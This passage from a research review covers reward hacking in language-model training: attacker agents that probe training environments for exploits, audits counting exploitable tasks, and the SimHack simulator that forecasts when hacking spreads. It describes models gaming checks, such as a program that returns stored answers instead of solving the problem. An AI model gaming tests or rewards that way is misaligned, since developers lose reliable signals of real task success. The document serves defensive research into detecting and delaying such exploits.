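The loop made exploits much harder to find and barely affected honest work. But an attacker who could read the code still succeeded in nearly two thirds of attempts, so clearly many errors remained. A policy in training usually can't see the code and isn't told to cheat, so it is less likely to find an exploit in any one rollout, but a training run contains far more rollouts than this test contained attacks.

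Repeating the search helped. When Zeng and colleagues instead collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task and fixed the flaws they exploited all at once, attacks with access to the code succeeded 83.3 percent of the time. Without the checks on repairs, that rate was 72.5 percent, but only 83.0 percent of honest attempts passed.

They also report that, across all their benchmarks, 201 of the 295 tasks that Opus 5 had originally exploited without hints resisted three further attacks. This is weak evidence that any single task is secure, because an exploit that succeeds in half of all attempts would still fail three times in a row one time in eight.

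Even the number of exploitable tasks is uncertain. Zeng and colleagues' audit lists 409 of 1,860 tasks as exploitable. In Terminal Bench 2.0, it counts 47 of the 89 tasks, while the earlier paper counted 13. Both papers report the same total of 3,632 successful attacks, so the difference may come from how tasks were counted rather than a more thorough search.

Xiaomi describes a similar search before real training in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on its language model. A dedicated "hack agent" probed the software-repair environments, guided by examples from early experiments. It found many exploits that had not appeared during training and that existing clean-up procedures did not cover. Xiaomi tightened access and ran the agent again until it could no longer exploit any environment. The company still audited rollouts throughout training. That seems sensible, since the hack agent,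 like any policy, can reveal only the errors it reaches, and the model being trained may reach others.

Each finding from such a search comes with a working exploit, so reviewers should be less likely to dismiss it by mistake than the bare flags in Anthropic's environment reviews. It is harder to tell how many exploits the search misses. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) plants detectable exploits in text-based games to measure how readily models use them. Developers could also use planted exploits to test a search. If it found 80 of 100 planted exploits and 40 real ones, they might guess that about 10 real ones remained. That estimate assumes real exploits are as easy to find as planted ones, but those that nobody thought of are probably harder to find.

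### Forecasting when a known exploit will take over

If developers know about a loophole but cannot close it, they may want to know how long they can train before the policy exploits it regularly. Deng and colleagues built SimHack to predict this onset, again defined as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. Their 325 training runs contain more than 19 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

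SimHack does not simulate the neural network. For each programming problem, it stores only the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, a hack, or something else. One simulated training step works like this:

1. Choose the problems and the number of rollouts that the planned training recipe specifies.
2. Draw the behaviour of each rollout at random from the stored probabilities.
3. Compare each reward with the others for the same problem, as GRPO does, to get its advantage.
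4. Use these advantages to change the probabilities for all the problems, including those not in the batch.

The changes apply to the logarithms of the odds. SimHack keeps the starting log-odds of each behaviour against "something else" and adds an offset $\Delta$, which begins at zero. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over several steps, the update is

$$\Delta_{t+1}=\Delta_t+\eta_t\,(A_t\odot\Delta_t+b_t)$$

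where $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. $A_t$ strengthens or weakens the changes that training has already made, and $b_t$ adds new ones. Both depend on the sampled batch and on learned numbers that describe how strongly success on one problem affects behaviour on another. If a problem starts with 29 percent correct answers, 1 percent hacks and 70 percent other answers, an offset of 3 for hacks alone multiplies their odds against other answers by about 20, and raises their share to about 17 percent.

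Deng and colleagues fitted these numbers to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then simulated eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model, 100 times each, and compared the results with ten real runs per recipe. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 percent on average, about half the error from using five real runs of a recipe to predict the other five. The correlation between the predicted and real order of the recipes was 0.85 for SimHack and 0.67 for the five real runs.

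One of the eight recipes, the one with the lowest learning rate, makes the average error look slightly too low. Both methods predicted its median onset exactly, probably because hacking never reached half of the rollouts. When that happens, the onset is counted as the last step. Without this recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9 percent, still about half that of the real runs.

The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and a single run of the larger model took about 49, so the simulator seems to save compute for anyone comparing more than a few recipes. However, it also needs the starting probabilities, which Deng and colleagues estimated from 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems. That is about a million answers, roughly 20 times as many as an average run of the larger model generates, but they only had to do this once for each starting model.

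#### Starting rate, batch size and task order

Differences between recipes also explain why Deng and colleagues' finding about the initial hacking rate does not contradict Prime Intellect's table, in which rarer words generally took longer to spread. Suppose a policy trained with one recipe hacks in 1 percent of rollouts and its odds of hacking grow by 5 percent per step, while a policy trained with another hacks in 0.1 percent and its odds grow by 25 percent. The first policy hacks in half of its rollouts after about 94 steps, and the second after about 31. Within either recipe, a more common exploit would still reach half of rollouts sooner than a rarer one that grew at the same rate. SimHack starts from the initial rate and adds the growth that this rate alone cannot predict.

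Larger groups of rollouts can make onset earlier partly because the study measures time in steps, not rollouts. A developer who used small groups to delay onset, then trained for more steps to compensate, might gain little.

The simulated update also fits Deng and colleagues' tentative explanation for the early onset in easy-first orders. If 16 rollouts on a problem include eight correct answers and one hack, the hack's advantage is about 0.9. On a hard problem where the hack is the only success, its advantage is about 3.9, so the update reinforces each hack much more strongly.

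Deng and colleagues used a simulator, SimHack, to select the four task orders that nearly doubled the average time to onset. Accuracy before onset was also 4.7 percent higher, in relative terms, than under the standard orders. People designed the candidate orders, so these improvements were not due to the simulator alone. But its predictions were informative, since simulated and real onset had a correlation of 0.79 across all eight orders.

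SimHack can also rank problems by how strongly a hack on one spreads to others. One of the top three examples was a program that was supposed to count the ways to colour a grid but returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for every other size. A developer could inspect such problems first, even if hacks on them are not especially common.

#### Only exploits that somebody has already found

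SimHack depends on a detector that labels each rollout as a hack or not, and on earlier runs in the same environment that show how hacking spreads. Deng and colleagues studied two loopholes that they understood well enough to write precise detection rules. If a policy used an exploit that the rules did not cover, SimHack would misclassify it, even as a correct answer if it also fooled the full tests, and would forecast nothing unusual.

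Very rare exploits are hard to forecast even when the detector works. If none of the 1,024 answers to a problem is a hack, SimHack replaces the estimate of zero with a small positive number so that it can calculate the logarithm. The true rate could be 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 2 million, and the forecast cannot distinguish these rates unless hacks on other problems provide more information.

A developer who delays hacking with a safer task order and stops training before it spreads may get a better model from that run. But the reward error remains in the environment, and a longer run or a different policy can still reach it.
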